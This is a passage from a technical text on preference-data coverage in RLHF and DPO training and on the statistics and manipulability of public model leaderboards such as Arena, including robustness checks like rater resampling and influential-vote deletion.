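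Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, analyse how much this helps. Suppose raters compared responses written by the starting model π₀, and let C be the largest ratio π(y)/π₀(y) for any response y and any policy π within the KL limit. If the reward model's average squared error on the data is ε, the loss from training on its scores is at most a constant times C × √ε. The ratio matters because an error on a rare response has little effect on ε but a large effect on a policy that writes that response often.

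C can be very large even under a strict limit on KL divergence. With a KL divergence of 1, a tenth of the trained model's answers could be a response that the starting model would write less than once in 200,000 attempts. The KL penalty therefore protects less well than pessimism, which directly accounts for how much evidence there is. Song and colleagues conjecture that with a KL penalty alone, covering one good policy would not be enough.

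Direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model, needs even more coverage. Suppose the starting model writes responses 1 and 2 half the time each and never writes response 3, and raters prefer response 1 to response 2 by 60 to 40. With the penalty strength set to 1, DPO fits the votes best when the trained model writes response 1 one and a half times as often as response 2. A model that writes the three responses with probabilities of 60%, 40% and 0% fits the votes exactly as well as one with probabilities of 6%, 4% and 90%, even though the second nearly always writes a response nobody has judged. Training with a reward model avoids this if its scores are bounded, because the developer samples the model's current responses and penalises those that the starting model would never have written.

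In real language models, the probabilities of different responses can't vary as freely as this, because they depend on the same parameters. Even so, Song and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty on freshly sampled responses improved DPO without new human labels. For a summarization model with 2.8 billion parameters, the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, and the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, ordinary DPO lowered a Llama 3 model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while the modified version kept it at 8.09. Full reinforcement learning with a reward model still achieved a higher win rate on summarization.

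### Fresh comparisons during training

A more direct solution is to ask raters about the language model's current outputs. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) notes that most existing implementations instead collect preferences once and train on that fixed dataset.

Suppose the starting model cites a source in 1% of its answers, and raters prefer an answer with a source 80% of the time. Among 1,000 random pairs, only about 20 will contain exactly one answer with a source, so the standard error of the reward model's weight on sources is 0.56. If the estimated weight is about right, moderate training, with a KL penalty of strength 0.5, could raise the share of answers with a source to 14%. Another 1,000 pairs from the updated model would then include about 240 with exactly one sourced answer. The standard error after both rounds would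 be about 0.16, compared with 0.40 if all 2,000 pairs had come from the starting model.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove that this process works more generally. Each round of training moves the model closer to the target, which makes the next round of comparisons more informative. If only the starting model's outputs are available, the number of comparisons needed to reduce the error to ε grows in the worst case as C/ε², where C now measures how poorly that model covers the target's features. With fresh comparisons each round, it grows as C × log(1/ε). This rate can't continue indefinitely, because votes are noisy and even n perfectly chosen ones can't reduce the error faster than 1/√n, but the starting model's poor coverage no longer makes every vote less informative.

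The first batch has to be large enough for this to begin. With 50 pairs in the example, there is a 37% chance that none would contain exactly one answer with a source. Developers should also keep including some older or deliberately varied outputs, because once 99% of answers cite a source, informative pairs become as rare as they were at the start. Kim and colleagues offer an alternative that needs only two rounds. It chooses pairs to minimize the largest uncertainty about any feature difference. A developer who knows the features can calculate this uncertainty before training.

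In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tested how many labels such methods can save. They trained a Gemma model with nine billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts, with one comparison per prompt. Their baseline collected every comparison from the starting model. Their best method updated both the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons. For each prompt, it generated sixteen responses, used 100 small networks attached to the reward model to find the pair whose outcome was most uncertain, and requested a vote on that pair. When the prompt asked about the sentiment of a comment, it tended to compare "positive" with "Neutral" rather than two wordings of "positive".

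This method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the baseline's result with 200,000. The researchers also project that a million comparisons would match a billion under the baseline, but that figure extrapolates the baseline's curve to 5,000 times the data they collected. The tenfold reduction is better supported, though it comes from several changes at once, including one that stops training from collapsing. The votes came from a single larger reward model trained on human feedback, and the researchers used the same model to evaluate the results. Real raters disagree, which could make uncertain pairs less useful. Some pairs are hard to predict because people are divided on them, and more votes won't make the split less even.

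### A unanimous preference reversed

Complete coverage, where every rater judges every pair, still doesn't guarantee a sensible reward model. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a linear reward model trained on such data can rank A above B even when every rater prefers B.

In a small example, two-thirds of raters care only about friendliness and one-third only about accuracy. Each rater always votes for the output that does better on the feature they care about, and every rater compares all four outputs in the table. The last column gives the scores from standard Bradley-Terry training, with A's score set to zero.

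| Output | Friendliness | Accuracy | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.015 |
| C | 1 | −2 | 0.44 |
| D | 6 | −3 | 0.87 |

Everyone prefers B to A because B is slightly better on both features. On each of the other five pairs, the friendlier output wins two-thirds of the votes. Training gives friendliness a weight of 0.045 and accuracy a weight of −0.20, so B scores below A.

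The weight on accuracy is negative because C and D beat A by the same margin, even though D's lead over A in friendliness is six times C's. A large weight on friendliness would predict an overwhelming win for D. C is two units less accurate than A and D is three, so a negative weight on accuracy fits the similar margins better. The unanimous votes for B have little influence because A and B are so alike that no moderate weights could predict a clear win for either.

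The reversal in the table is tiny, but the same weights give much worse results for new responses. A response one unit friendlier and three units more accurate than A would score 0.55 below A, although every rater would prefer it.

This failure happens because the model has to fit every comparison with only a few weights. Halpern and colleagues explain that training favours directions in feature space that many comparisons share or that have large feature differences, so it can violate a unanimous preference in a weaker direction. If the model could give each output any score, training would follow Borda scores and rank B above A.

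More flexible reward models can have the same problem. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) extends the result to polynomials of any fixed degree and to neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. The polynomial construction needs four outputs for a linear reward and 14 for a cubic one. Each counterexample is built for a model of a given size, so a larger model might fit the same data without the error. The proofs don't establish how often the problem affects the large networks that companies use.

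Perfect agreement among many raters is also rare. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A response that is less helpful and more toxic could then receive the higher reward.

Researchers have proposed two kinds of remedy, one of which changes how the votes are combined. Ge and colleagues give a rule for linear rewards that respects unanimous preferences and any consistent majority ranking that a linear reward can produce. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a practical algorithm that accepts partial preferences and violates these two requirements less often than linear Bradley-Terry training on synthetic and real data.

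The other remedy changes which outputs raters compare. Hollender and Kraiczy prove, under suitable assumptions, that standard linear training respects unanimity if the feature differences between compared outputs are spread evenly over all directions and have equal lengths. In the example, this would give both features positive weights, with friendliness weighted twice as heavily. A developer can't easily write responses that differ in every direction, but could give more weight to comparisons in underrepresented directions. Even the ideal design doesn't guarantee that the reward model will follow a consistent majority ranking.

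Adding features doesn't always make a reward model more accurate. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) separate a reward model's error into two parts. One comes from treating different responses as identical, and richer features reduce it. The other comes from majority cycles, which no single score can fit, and richer features can expose more of them. In experiments with joke ratings, sushi ratings and chatbot answers, a medium number of features often gave the lowest total error. A model could ignore extra features, so this result probably also reflects limited data or imperfect training. So developers can't assume that a richer model will make up for a poor choice of comparisons.

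### When the strength of a preference is missing

Votes can also mislead when all raters agree. Suppose a language model can answer a type of maths problem directly or by checking each step, but can't tell in advance which problems are tricky. On 90 problems out of 100, the direct answer is worth 1 and the careful answer is worth 0.95 because it is longer. On the other ten, the direct answer is wrong and worth 0, while the careful one is still worth 0.95. The direct method wins 90% of comparisons but has a lower average value, 0.90 against 0.95. This resembles the earlier case of a minority of raters with strong preferences, except that here the minority is a set of prompts.

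Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that no training method can avoid this problem using comparisons alone, even with unlimited, error-free votes collected during training. In the worst case, the best achievable model outperforms the trained one by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of strategies available to the model. They conclude that such tasks need people to score responses on a meaningful scale. A developer who suspects this problem would therefore gain more from asking raters how much better a response is than from covering more pairs.

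### More prompts, more outputs or more raters

A developer with a fixed number of labels can spread them over many prompts, compare several outputs for each prompt, or ask several raters about the same pair. The following invented example shows the effect of this choice on one quantity, the share of votes that detailed answers win against brief ones. The share averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 15 points between prompts and 10 points between pairs of answers to the same prompt. Each plan uses 10,000 labels, each from a different rater.

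| Prompts | Pairs per prompt | Raters per pair | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 points |
| 2,000 | 5 | 1 | 0.58 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.62 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 0.74 points |

Collecting one label per prompt gives the most precise average because each label adds a new prompt, pair and rater. Using more prompts also tends to cover more kinds of feature difference, which usually matters more for a reward model than the precision of any one average. Having several raters label some of the prompts reduces precision only slightly. If 9,000 prompts have one label each and another 100 have ten raters each, the standard error is 0.52 points, and the developer can also see how often raters are divided.

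Having a rater compare several responses per prompt makes sense when prompts are long, since the rater reads each prompt only once. Zhu and colleagues describe how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early model trained with human feedback. A rater ranked K responses to a prompt, and the developers split each ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs for training. Zhu and colleagues prove that training on these pairs gives correct weights with enough data if rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, but that fitting the whole ranking at once is more precise.

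As with smaller blocks, a ranking contains less information than its number of pairs suggests. Ranking nine equally good responses gives 36 pairs but only about as much information as 12 independent comparisons. The nine responses also provide at most eight independent feature differences, all for the same prompt. A developer can get some of the benefit of extra responses without extra labels, as Asghari and colleagues did when they generated sixteen responses and requested a vote on only two.

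More raters per pair help measure disagreement only if the developer keeps the individual votes. Halpern and colleagues note that many deployments reduce them to a majority label. If each of five raters has a 70% chance of choosing the better response, keeping only the majority verdict discards nearly half of the information in their votes. It also changes what the reward model learns, because a 51–49 split counts as much as a unanimous vote. If each response's score can vary freely and every pair is compared equally often, training on majority labels would rank responses by how many pairwise majority votes they win instead of by their Borda scores.

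The choice also depends on what the data is for. A dataset for studying disagreement, such as Community Alignment, needs several raters per prompt. Asghari and colleagues gave each prompt a single label because they were testing how quickly a model could improve. For an ordinary reward model, a reasonable plan is to collect most labels on different prompts that resemble real use, using responses from the current language model, and to reserve perhaps a tenth for pairs that several raters judge. If the information matrix shows that an important feature has hardly varied, the next labels should go to pairs that differ in that feature.

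## Coverage for public model rankings

An arena ranks only a few hundred models, so it can compare many of them directly, whereas no developer can compare every possible response. But the list of models keeps changing, companies choose which of their models to enter, and most visitors leave after a few votes. These conditions create gaps in coverage that more votes may not fill.

### How Arena chooses pairs and fits scores

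In 2024 the founders of Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, proposed favouring the pairs for which one more vote would reduce uncertainty most. If a pair has n votes and its win rate has an estimated variance of V, its chance of selection is proportional to

√(V/n) − √(V/(n + 1)).

Under the sampling rule, a pair of models with 100 votes would come up about eight times as often as an equally variable pair with 400. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends this rule but reports no evidence that the site was using it in 2025.

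Under Arena's current, simpler policy, public models typically have equal chances of selection, with adjustments for the integrity of the leaderboard and for visitors' experience (*Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*). The version of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), cited extra battles for new and leading models as an example. Neither version specifies how large the adjustments are. Every battle includes at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles are between two public models, so up to 80% may involve an unreleased model under an anonymous label.

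Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes. Since July 2025, it has given less weight to battles that appear more often, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. Arena's policy describes the resulting scores as unbiased regardless of the sampling probabilities. The weights limit how much the sampling rates affect the scores, but when voters disagree, the scores still depend on which models are on the list.

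Arena has also changed where its votes come from. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of its direct chats, in which a visitor talks to one model, into battles between two random models. It has counted votes from these battles since May. Their prompts are longer, harder and more often about coding than those in ordinary battles. Arena found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, so it added a correction for each bias.

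### Reading the uncertainty

A 400-point lead on Arena's scale means odds of ten to one. A 100-point lead therefore predicts a 64% win rate and a 10-point lead about 51%. Arena publishes a confidence interval, a raw rank without ties and a rank spread beside each score. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the lower end of its own. The table applies these rules to four invented models.

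| Model | Score | Interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1470 | 1464–1476 | 1 | 1–3 |
| B | 1466 | 1460–1472 | 2 | 1–3 |
| C (new, few votes) | 1461 | 1449–1473 | 3 | 1–4 |
| D | 1453 | 1448–1458 | 4 | 3–4 |

Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. By this rule A and D are tied, because either could be third, even though A's whole interval lies above D's. The spread is useful for judging how certain a model's rank is, but it is a poor test of whether one model beats another. That comparison requires the standard error of the difference between the two scores.

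### Unequal sampling

*The Leaderboard Illusion* is a critical audit of the site covering January 2024 to April 2025. The researchers combined public records of about two million battles with leaderboard histories and 5,800 battles they collected from the site themselves. The data covered 243 models from 42 developers. The researchers disclose that several of them worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the arena.

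Their first criticism is that some models appear in far more battles than others. Between January and March 2025, the highest daily share of battles reached by a single model from each company was 34% for OpenAI and Google, 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka. A model that stayed at 34% would collect votes ten times as fast as one at 3.3%, and its score would have about a third of the other's standard error.

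Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because visitors get better answers that way. It also disputed a figure of 8.8% for open models' share of the data, putting the share at 40.9%. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as open. The audit estimates that fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data and less open models with downloadable parameters received another 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

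Uneven sampling mainly makes scores less precise, and the weights Arena introduced three months after the audit limit how much it shifts them. But developers also get prompts from battles, which they can use as training data. The researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from the arena. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, the version with no arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against Llama 3.1 8B, and the version with 70% arena data won 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, did not improve.

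Arena objected that the result does not measure a gain on the live site, because Arena-Hard uses a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge. But the experiment suggests that developers can tune a model to the kinds of questions visitors ask, and developers with more battles see more of those questions. Arena still shares conversations from private tests with the developers whose models it is testing.

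### Private tests and lucky scores

The audit also alleges that some developers privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best score. The researchers counted 27 private models from Meta and ten from Google in early 2025, and none from academic labs. They identified the developers by asking each model who made it, which is an imperfect method. Arena replied that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had capacity for.

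The highest-scoring of several versions may be better than the others or may have scored highest by chance. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest-scoring of 50 identical versions would score about 14 points too high on average. Arena's own estimate of this excess, for 50 tests and 3,000 votes, is about 11 points.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* suggests a much larger gain, but its figures are inconsistent. One passage gives about 50 points from testing 20 versions, and another gives about 100 from ten. Even the lower figure would require the versions' measured scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, far more than luck produces with 3,000 votes. Arena pointed out that the researchers chose the spread in this simulation arbitrarily. Most of such a gain would come from finding a version that voters really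 prefer, which is a legitimate use of testing, although it favors developers who can test more versions.

The researchers also entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlapped and the gap was ordinary noise. But a developer who published only the higher score would still benefit from that noise. With standard errors of about 11 points, the higher of two identical copies' scores is on average about 6 points above the model's true rating.

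Arena responded by labelling some scores as preliminary. It originally planned to do this only when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Since September 2025, it has applied the label to any model it tested anonymously before release, until the model has enough fresh votes. The current policy doesn't specify whether the test votes then stop counting. If they still count, fresh votes would reduce the error from lucky test votes but not remove it. A model that starts 14 points too high after 3,000 test votes would still be about 7 points too high after 3,000 fresh ones.

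The audit also recommended publishing every private result and limiting how many private versions each developer can test at a time, for example to three. Arena's policy includes neither measure. Developers can still test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw a model during testing.

### Retired models and weak links

The audit's third charge is that models disappeared without notice. The researchers found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, while the site's code listed only 47 as retired. About 88% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source models had disappeared, compared with 80% of proprietary ones. Arena promised to mark retired models clearly, and its policy now refers to a public list of them. It may retire a model that is no longer available, that has a newer version, or that cheaper models from several developers have outperformed.

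Retiring a model limits coverage because voters can never compare it directly with models added later. Any comparison has to go through bridging models, which stayed long enough to be compared with both. If there is only one bridging model, with 100 votes against each of the other two, and all three are about equally good, the standard error of the gap between the old model and the new one is 49 points. With ten such bridging models, it falls to about 16. Calculating effective resistance, described earlier, would reveal a shortage of bridging models before anyone published the ranking.

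A simulation of 2,000 battles among seven models restricted which models could meet, and the resulting ranking put four of them in the wrong places. A well-connected set of 2,000 battles gave the correct order. This shows that poor connectivity can distort a ranking, but not that Arena's own comparison graph has become disconnected. Arena also keeps using old votes that involve retired models, which preserves links that would otherwise be lost.

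Old votes become less relevant when visitors start asking different questions. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, and a retired model that was good at Russian can't gain from the change. In another simulation, four models first competed mostly on one kind of task and then mostly on another. One model beat a rival 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. Retiring that rival before the change produced a different ranking from keeping it.

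An arena could preserve these links by keeping a few models of different ages and strengths in regular use, even after better ones arrive. The researchers instead suggest retiring the bottom 30% of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models separately. That would treat the three groups more equally but might not keep the models that connect one period with another.

### When one model's removal reorders the rest

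A stronger kind of removal deletes a model together with all its past votes. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) estimate how this would change the other models' scores. They find that removing an influential model can reorder many of the others. Their framework also measures sensitivity to dropping individual votes.

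One reason is that the deleted votes may have connected parts of the graph that are now separate. Another is that voters disagree, so the removal changes which preferences determine the order. In the earlier example, 60% of raters ranked three outputs A, B, C and the rest ranked them B, C, A. B came first when all pairs counted equally. Without C, only the comparison between A and B remains, and A wins it 60 to 40.

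Arena avoids the immediate version of this problem by keeping retired models' votes. But the problem still occurs when a reader filters a leaderboard, for instance to show only open models, if the site refits the scores on only the battles among the remaining models. Refitting the scores with each model left out in turn would show which ranks depend heavily on a single competitor.

### Entering the same model twice

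A developer can also gain from luck without private testing, by publicly entering several copies of one model. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) analyse this strategy in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*. They assume that the Bradley-Terry model is correct, so the gain comes only from the limited number of votes.

If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies of its model instead of one, there are 14 models and that developer's chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%. Each copy collects its own votes, so each has its own chance of a lucky score. A copy also changes the competition for everyone else, which could hurt the developer, but Hays and colleagues prove that this effect shrinks as votes accumulate. With enough models and enough votes per pair, adding a copy raises the developer's chance of coming first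 whenever the original has a realistic chance of winning and the developer isn't already certain to win.

Scores at the top of the leaderboard are so close that a little luck can change a model's rank. When Hays and colleagues wrote, the first-ranked model had a 58% chance of beating the twentieth, a gap of 56 points, or about 3 points per place. They treated the published scores from January 1, 2026 as true, simulated new votes and measured how far the best copy of each model would rise. Some models gained seven or more places from a single extra copy. The gains were larger in categories such as coding, which had 30 or fewer votes per pair.

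Their remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each developer to rank its own models. The arena then gives each model the lowest score among itself and the models its developer ranked above it. Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model and ranks copy X first. If X scores 1450 and the other copy scores 1462, both end up with 1450. If the scores are the other way round, X keeps its 1462. Either way, the developer's best score is the one X received, so the second copy can't raise it. The arena doesn't need to know which models are copies.

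Hays and colleagues prove that a developer can gain little by entering anything other than one copy of each model, and that the possible gain shrinks with the square root of the number of votes per pair. If developers rank their models correctly, the largest error in any score can't increase. But a developer may have a reason to rank them incorrectly if its best model is closed and its second-best is open. An unlucky score for the closed model would lower the score of the open one, which might otherwise have led the open-model leaderboard. To avoid this, Hays and colleagues suggest applying the correction separately within each leaderboard.

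A developer may also be honestly mistaken about which of its models is better, so another variant ignores the developer's ranking where two models' confidence intervals don't overlap. Neither variant addresses the advantage that near-duplicates can bring when voters disagree, and more votes would not remove it.

### A top three that fails 40% of users

A single ranking can serve some visitors badly even with unlimited votes, no private testing and no copies. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with six models and two populations.

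| | Rankings, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| First population | 60% rank ABCDEF; 40% rank FEDCBA |
| Second population (10% each) | ABCFDE, CBDFEA, CDAFBE, AEBFDC, BEDFAC, ADEFCB, ADEFBC, BCEFAD, BCEFDA, ACDFEB |

In both populations, the model that comes earlier in the alphabet wins every pair by 60 to 40, so a Bradley-Terry leaderboard ranks the models from A to F. Suppose visitors try the top three models and keep the one they like best. In the first population, 40% of visitors find only the three models they like least. In the second, every visitor finds their favourite, because A is the favourite of 50%, B of 30% and C of 20%.

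Replacing C with F in the top three would give everyone in the first population their favourite. In the second population, 20% of visitors would lose their favourite, although they could still have their second or third choice. The organiser can't tell from pair results which population is voting, so they can't judge whether the change is worth making.

### Local stability

Haghtalab and colleagues call a group of k top models locally stable if, for every model outside the group, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to every model in the group. A full ranking is locally stable if its top k models meet this condition for every k. Local stability resembles justified representation, the earlier standard for choosing comments, but is based on users' rankings instead of their approvals.

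In the first population, 40% of users prefer F to all of A, B and C. A group of three models may leave out at most 33% of users, so the alphabetical ranking fails. It also fails at four and five models, where the limits are 25% and 20%. The top two models are acceptable because a group of two may leave out up to half of the users. Like justified representation, the standard protects large groups of users who agree on a model, but not every user with unusual preferences.

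The proposed algorithm builds a group of k models in rounds.

1. Identify the users whom the models chosen so far don't serve well. At the start, this means everyone.
2. Calculate a lottery over small sets of models such that, whichever single model is proposed as an alternative, few of these users would prefer it to the whole set drawn.
3. Choose the set from the lottery that leaves the fewest of these users poorly served. A set serves a user well if, at least about a quarter of the time, it offers them something as good as a random set from the lottery would.
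4. Add the chosen set to the group and repeat with a set about half the size.

Each round cuts the share of poorly served users to roughly a quarter of its previous level, so the later, smaller sets need to cover far fewer people. To produce a ranking, the organiser runs the algorithm for groups of one, two, four, eight and so on, and places each group's new models below those already ranked.

The proven guarantee is weak. For one group of k models, it limits the share of users who prefer some model outside the group to about 16/k, which rules out nothing until the group has more than 16 models. For a full ranking, the limit is at least 64/k. The algorithm's usefulness for a top ten therefore depends on how it performs in practice.

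Haghtalab and colleagues tested for local stability using simulated users based on the 2025 Arena release. They took the 20 highest-scoring models and fitted a separate ranking for each of the 20 largest prompt categories. Each simulated user ranked the models by a random variation on one category's ranking. With little variation, the ordinary Bradley-Terry leaderboard violated local stability for the top four and top five. With moderate variation, it failed only for the top five, and with very high variation it didn't fail at all, because no large group agreed on an alternative. The new algorithm produced stable rankings in every case. A simpler version that adds one model at a time did too, and performed slightly better, although it has no strong guarantee.

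These results show that the problem can arise with realistic differences between categories, but not how often it affects real visitors. The simulation treats someone who asks about code and someone who asks for a poem as different users with fixed tastes. In reality, the same person may make both requests and may be happy to use a different model for each.

### More comparisons than visitors give

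The algorithm needs roughly k comparisons from each user because it has to determine whether that user has a favourite inside the group. For example, checking whether someone prefers an outside model to every model in a top ten may require comparing it with all ten. The estimate of "roughly k" also omits some large factors, one of which is 400 even at a setting that weakens the guarantee from about 16/k to 39/k.

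Visitors usually cast far fewer votes. The average voter in the 2024 log cast 3.7, enough to check a top three at best, and only if the site chose the right pairs. The algorithm chooses each pair based on the same person's earlier answers, whereas Arena's published method chose pairs without considering who was voting. The algorithm also assumes that someone who prefers one model to another will choose it every time. Real votes depend on the prompt and the particular responses, so each comparison might need several votes.

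An arena could instead recruit a separate panel for this purpose. With 20 models and a proposed top ten, a panel member whose choices were consistent could identify their favourite of the ten in nine comparisons. They would then make ten more to compare that favourite with each of the other ten models. A panel of 400 people would make 7,600 comparisons, fewer than many individual models receive on Arena. If 10% of the public preferred some model outside the top ten to every model in it, the panel's estimate of that share would have a standard error of 1.5 percentage points.

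### What each claim requires

To claim that one model beats another, an organiser needs direct votes between them on the relevant prompts. About 780 decisive votes give an 80% chance of detecting a true 55–45 advantage at the usual 95% confidence level. Hays and colleagues report that Arena typically has only tens to hundreds of votes per pair. Indirect evidence is weaker, especially for comparing two versions of one model.

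A full order is much harder to establish. With 10,000 votes for each of two models in a well-connected arena, the 95% margin of error on the gap between them is about 10 points, or roughly three places near the top of the leaderboard. Reliably separating two neighbouring models 3 points apart would take more than 200,000 votes for each. An organiser who publishes a full order should therefore show rank spreads, keep bridging models active, count only fresh votes for models that went through private tests, and state how much weight each pair of models gets.

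To claim that the top ten includes a model that suits most users, an organiser needs several votes from each person, with a record of which votes came from the same person. The people must also resemble the intended users, so the most active visitors are a poor substitute for a recruited panel. Without such votes, the organiser can report that the ten models win most often on average, but can't rule out that a large minority would prefer a model outside the top ten.

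## How to test what the missing judgments could change

After collection ends, an organiser can still test how much the result depends on which judgments they happened to collect. Different checks expose different weaknesses, so a dataset can pass some easily and fail another.

| Check | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Links between outputs | Comparisons that depend on a few connecting votes | Bias or carelessness in the votes |
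| Resampling votes and raters | Results that another sample of similar people might change | Kinds of people who never took part |
| Dropping influential votes | Results that a handful of votes decide | Errors that most votes share |
| Bounds over missing judgments | Results that the unseen answers could overturn | How likely those answers are, and what people outside the panel think |

### Check the links

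To make sure that finite scores exist, the analyst first checks that the comparison graph is connected and that a chain of wins leads from every output to every other. They then calculate effective resistances and look for weak links by deleting each pair's votes in turn. In the earlier plan with two groups of five outputs, this would identify the pair that joins the groups.

This check is worth repeating within each group of raters. Suppose teachers compared output A with B and B with C, while programmers compared C with D and D with E. The whole graph is connected, but neither group's comparisons link A to E, so the estimated gap between A and E mixes the tastes of both groups.

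### Resample raters as well as votes

The bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary from one sample to another. The analyst draws votes at random from the dataset, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, then refits the scores. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the values for a score gap form a confidence interval for that gap.

Resampling individual votes treats each one as an independent draw. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that real preference data often break this assumption, for instance because the same person judges several prompts. The remedy is to resample raters instead, and to include all of a rater's votes each time that rater is drawn.

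Resampling by vote can greatly understate the error. When 100 raters from the earlier divided population each answer ten times, it gives a typical error of 1.6 points for A's share, while resampling by rater gives the correct figure of about 4.6 points. If the two methods give similar errors, repeated votes from the same people have little effect on the error.

The same reasoning applies to prompts. MT-Bench has 80 questions and 3,355 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, or about 42 votes per question and 58 per person on average. An analyst who wants to know how the models would do on new questions should resample the questions too.

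Resampling by rater requires an identifier that links each person's votes. It also works poorly with only a handful of raters. In that case, the analyst can leave out one rater at a time and see whether the result changes. In an arena, it makes sense to refit the scores without the most active 1% of voters. But resampling cannot add judgments from a missing group. If only teachers judged A, for example, every new sample will contain only teachers' judgments of A.

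### Find the votes that decide the result

The bootstrap shows the effect of random changes, but a ranking can also depend on a few particular votes. Trying every possible deletion is infeasible because there are more than 10¹⁹⁴ ways to remove 57 votes from 57,000, according to MIT News (*Study*, 2026). Huang and colleagues therefore use an approximation to find deletions likely to change the ranking, then check them exactly.

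1. Fit Bradley-Terry scores to all the votes, and take the leader A and its closest rival B.
2. Estimate how much the gap between A and B would change without each vote, including votes between other models.
3. Select the votes whose removal would shrink the gap most, up to a chosen limit, such as 1% of the data.
4. Remove those votes and refit the scores. If B now leads, the test has shown that the ranking depends on them.
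5. If A still leads, repeat the test with the next-closest rival.

To test a top five, the analyst repeats this test for pairs with one model inside the five and one outside, starting with the closest pair and stopping at the first change. Huang and colleagues ran the tests for first place and the top five on about 50,000 votes in under three minutes on a personal computer.

The estimate in step 2 can use the matrix L⁺ from the calculation of effective resistance. If C beat D in a vote, and the fitted model gave C a chance p of winning, removing that vote changes the gap s(A) − s(B) by about

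−(1 − p) × (L⁺(A,C) − L⁺(A,D) − L⁺(B,C) + L⁺(B,D)).

The first factor is large when the result was surprising. The second is large when a comparison of C with D is highly relevant to A or B, as it is when C or D is itself A or B.

Removing two votes from a Chatbot Arena release of 57,477 human votes changed the leader from OpenAI's GPT-4-1106-preview to a later version, GPT-4-0125-preview. In both votes, the later version had lost to a much weaker model on a programming question. One voter asked how to make Python code that others could install and preferred an answer that broke off mid-sentence. When shown both pairs of answers, GPT-5.1 rated the later version's answer clearly better each time.

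Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, told MIT News that such voters may have clicked the wrong button, paid little attention or not known which answer was better. But an unusual preference is not necessarily a mistake. An organiser who deleted votes after seeing which model they hurt could pick the winner, so the organiser should set any rule for excluding votes before seeing the ranking and apply it to every model.

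Deleting three votes from the same data changed the top five, and deleting one changed the top ten. Confidence intervals only partly protected the ranking against such changes. When Huang and colleagues ranked models by whether their intervals overlapped, removing 29 votes added another model to the tie for first place.

MT-Bench was far more stable. Replacing GPT-4 with Anthropic's Claude-v1 at the top required deleting 92 of the 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest that expert raters and carefully designed questions explain the difference. The benchmark also has only six models, which makes a near-tie for first place less likely. Its stability may be less impressive than it looks, because two average raters together cast more than 92 votes. The test doesn't show whether removing any two raters would change the leader, so it can't replace resampling by rater.

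The test can also miss a fragile result. Several votes may each look unimportant because the others support the same conclusion, even though removing them all would overturn it. Statisticians call this masking. Finding a deletion that changes the ranking proves that the ranking is fragile, but it may still be fragile if the search finds none.

### Flip and add votes too

Oyarhoseini and colleagues extended the test to also cover reversing the winner of a vote and adding new votes. The table shows how many changes were enough to replace the leader. The 2025 column comes from Huang and colleagues, and the others come from the 2026 study, which tried changing up to 5% of the votes. In the last column, the model with the higher score wins every added vote.

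| Data | Votes or games | Dropped (2025) | Dropped (2026) | Flipped | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 22 |
| Vision Arena | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 | none found |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 | none found |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 | none found |
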